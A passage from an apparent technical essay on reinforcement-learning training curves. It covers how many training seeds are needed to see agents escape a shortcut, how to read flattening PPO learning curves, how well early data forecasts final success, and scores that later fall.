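After 500,000 environment steps in Berseth's experiments, PPO scored 0.07 with a sparse reward, given only at the end of each episode, and 0.23 with extra rewards along the way. Berseth continued training to 2 million steps only with the extra rewards, so the comparison can't show whether sparse reward limits PPO on these tasks or just slows it down.

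### How many seeds are enough

If a share f of training runs escape, the chance that n independent runs all fail is (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Share of runs that escape | Chance that 5 seeds all fail | Chance that 10 seeds all fail | Seeds needed for a 95% chance of seeing an escape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 29 |

Allchin mostly used five seeds. If agents escape the shortcut in 20% of runs, about a third of five-seed experiments would contain no escape.

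Five seeds per optimiser are also too few to establish anything but a very large difference between two optimisers. Suppose agents escape the shortcut in three of five runs with one optimiser and in none with the other. If the true escape rates were equal, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 17% of the time. For four escapes against none, the figure is just under 5%.

Fewer runs may be enough when training is stable. Khatri and colleagues repeated their main recipe three times and found that the estimated final success rate varied by at most 0.015, so they treated differences of up to 0.02 as noise. This margin would be much too small for Allchin's agents, whose average reward on mod_5 differed by 0.22 between two experiments.

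When some seeds escape and others don't, the average may not resemble any single run. Of the six Qwen2.5 agents on the seven-state counter, three peaked between iterations 150 and 165, one at 225 and one at 285, and the sixth never left the plateau. Their average would show only a modest rise spread over more than a hundred iterations. A report is more informative if it gives the number of agents that escaped, when each one did, and whether the escape lasted.

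The seeds must be training seeds. Berseth tested each PPO agent on 25 different episodes, which makes the estimate of how well that agent plays more precise, but trained only one agent for each task and difficulty level. The results therefore don't show how another training run would have turned out.

### When a learning curve flattens

Berseth's benchmark has four difficulty levels, with 148 PPO agents in total. Berseth recovered learning curves for 126 of them, and the table shows how often those agents succeeded during training.

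| Difficulty | Agents | 500,000 steps | 1 million | 1.5 million | 2 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 37 | 0.441 | 0.573 | 0.656 | 0.679 |
| Medium | 37 | 0.217 | 0.282 | 0.313 | 0.339 |
| Hard | 31 | 0.167 | 0.221 | 0.243 | 0.239 |
| Expert | 21 | 0.141 | 0.181 | 0.209 | 0.209 |
| All | 126 | 0.243 | 0.329 | 0.377 | 0.393 |

The overall gain in success from each extra half-million steps shrank from 0.086 to 0.048 and then to 0.016. If each further gain were a third of the one before, success would level off at about 0.40.

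The slowdown looks milder when measured by doublings of the training budget. Going from 500,000 to 1 million steps raised success by 0.086, and going from 1 million to 2 million raised it by 0.064. If the gain shrinks by the same ratio at the next doubling, success will reach about 0.44 at 4 million steps. Four data points are too few to show which extrapolation is better.

The agents stopped improving without having solved the tasks. On Berseth's scale, which runs from random play to the reference program, they scored only 0.23 after 500,000 steps and 0.29 after 2 million.

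An agent can also escape a shortcut while the average success rate stays nearly flat. Between 1.5 and 2 million steps, the success rate changed by at most 0.10 on 36 of the 37 tasks. But each figure is an average of up to four agents. With four agents, one could improve from 0.2 to 0.6 while the others stayed the same, and the average would rise by only 0.10. Berseth also smoothed the curves by averaging each evaluation with the 30 before it. If an agent failed every evaluation until the last ten and then succeeded in all of them, its smoothed success rate would end at only 0.32.

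The level of the curves is also uncertain, because each evaluation used only one episode. In the final tests, with 25 episodes for each of the 148 agents, average success was 0.135 after 500,000 steps and 0.196 after 2 million, about half what the curves suggest. The curves leave out 22 agents, all from the hard and expert levels, but this explains only part of the gap. Even if all 22 had scored zero, including them would have lowered the curves' average at 2 million steps only to about 0.33.

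The flattening shows that the last half-million steps brought little average improvement. Berseth treats this as a practical reason to stop at 2 million steps, and says it doesn't prove convergence. For a particular agent on a hard task, only a longer run could show whether it has reached its limit or is on a plateau before an escape.

### Forecasting from early data

Early results sometimes predict later ones well, and the best evidence comes from language models. Khatri and colleagues fitted the following curve to a model's success rate on problems they had held back from training:

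R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

C is the computing time used so far, R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the computing time at which the success rate has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Researchers fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for a model with 8 billion parameters and predicted that its success rate would level off at 0.645. When they continued training to 100,000 GPU-hours, it levelled off near 0.65. The prediction depended heavily on the shape of the curve, since a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, predicted a ceiling of 1.0 from the same data.

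These forecasts depend on stable training. Khatri and colleagues normally left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when less stable recipes often plateau too soon or depart from the curve. Their baseline recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, as more than a tenth of its responses reached the length limit. The formula can't predict such a breakdown, because its curve only rises when A is above R₀.

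Later work has extended the approach. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a law to 35 of 36 training runs at a time and uses it to predict the remaining run's whole reinforcement-learning curve. The rate of improvement was harder to predict than the general level of reward. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) justify curves of this kind theoretically, but they found that forecasts were more reliable for some training data and domains than for others.

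*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) extrapolates a model's outputs in a straight line from two earlier checkpoints. The extrapolated model averaged 0.467 over four maths and coding benchmarks, compared with 0.448 for the model that actually went through the training. Extrapolation may be a useful way to get a better model, but it overestimated the results of real training.

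Forecasts do much worse on a broader collection of runs. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected 682 public training runs. They gave forecasters the first 20% of each run, and language models were also given its settings, description and code. A skill of 0 means a forecast is no better than repeating the last value, and a skill of 1 means it is perfect.

| Type of curve | Best curve-fitting method | Best language model |
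| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss in pretraining and fine-tuning | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Reinforcement learning, mostly reward | 0.13 | 0.43 |

The two studies are compatible because they made forecasts under different conditions. Khatri and colleagues chose a stable recipe, measured success on 1,000 problems with 16 attempts each, and waited until halfway through the run to forecast the rest. Zhao and colleagues used noisy reward curves from more than 20 sources and forecast from only a fifth of each run. Zhao and colleagues also used their forecasts to choose which reinforcement-learning runs to continue, but this worked no better than continuing whichever runs were ahead.

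### Why a sudden escape breaks a forecast

A curve fitted too early can't reveal the ceiling. When C is much smaller than C_mid, the formula reduces to

R(C) ≈ R₀ + (A − R₀) × (C / C_mid)^B,

so a higher ceiling with a later midpoint gives the same early curve. Take B = 2. One run will eventually gain 0.2 and has its midpoint at 10,000 GPU-hours. Another will gain 0.4 and has its midpoint at about 14,100. After 1,000 GPU-hours, both have gained 0.002. After 100,000, the first has gained 0.20 and the second 0.39. An agent still at random level is harder to forecast, because it has made no gain to fit.

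Language models usually start from a better position. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests checking pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, as a low-compute way to predict whether reinforcement learning will help. If the model already succeeds occasionally, training has successes to reinforce from the start.

Cheng and colleagues found evidence that reinforcement learning largely reinforces strategies a model already has. They compared the strategies that a Qwen3 model used before and after reinforcement learning on maths, with 16 responses to each of 240 questions. Only 12.7% of the later responses used a strategy that was absent from the earlier responses to the same question, and some of those strategies may have been too rare to appear in the earlier responses. A GRU with random weights has no partly successful strategies for parity that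 training could reinforce.

Averaging over many problems also makes progress look smoother. If a model learns each of 1,000 problems suddenly but at different times, its average success rate will still rise gradually. One of Allchin's tasks has only one state machine to learn, so a sudden escape appears as a jump in the curve. A forecast for the Qwen2.5 agents based on the first 20% of training would have used the first 60 iterations, which ended long before any of the agents peaked.

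Zhao and colleagues found a similar problem with AI agents that do research, whose best score so far stays flat for long stretches and then jumps. On single runs, no forecaster did better than repeating the last value. Given several runs of the same task together, the forecasters could predict the median final score with a skill of about 0.33. Running several seeds may therefore make the typical outcome predictable even when the timing of any one escape isn't.

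Information from outside the training curve can also help predict how a run will end. Zhao and colleagues trained pairs of small language models whose training code differed by one change, which took effect only after the part of the run that the forecasters saw. Given a description of the change, two large language models correctly picked the run that would finish with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Picking the run that was ahead at that point was correct in only 46% of pairs. For hidden automata, the transition table is comparable information, although permutation structure can't show when an agent will escape a shortcut.

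### Good scores that later fall

Early success can mislead as much as early failure. The first three Qwen2.5 agents would have counted as near-optimal if Allchin had stopped training at iteration 165, but all three later fell below random play.

In the icy maze of Suau and colleagues, PPO's training reward did not show that the agent had stopped using the signal. The agent would have done well in an early test on the ice, so only repeated tests could reveal the change. Researchers therefore need to test agents under altered conditions throughout training, including after the training reward has levelled off.

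Language models also need such tests, although the cause may be different. In Khatri and colleagues' runs with small batches, the success rate on problems like those in training kept rising while scores on other benchmarks stagnated. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model and a Gemma 3 model on the same maths problems. Both got better at maths, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse.

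Even within maths, the result can depend on how many attempts the models get. Cheng and colleagues often found that a trained model solved more problems than the original model on the first attempt, but fewer when each had 1,024 attempts. Training made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but less likely to find rare solutions to the others.

Watching the training curve more closely is a poor substitute for these tests. Zhao and colleagues checked whether monitors could distinguish 100 runs that eventually failed from 200 healthy ones before the failures occurred. They allowed false alarms on one in five healthy runs. The best monitor flagged 41% of the failing runs in advance, not counting a monitor based on the same measurement that defined 38 of the failures.
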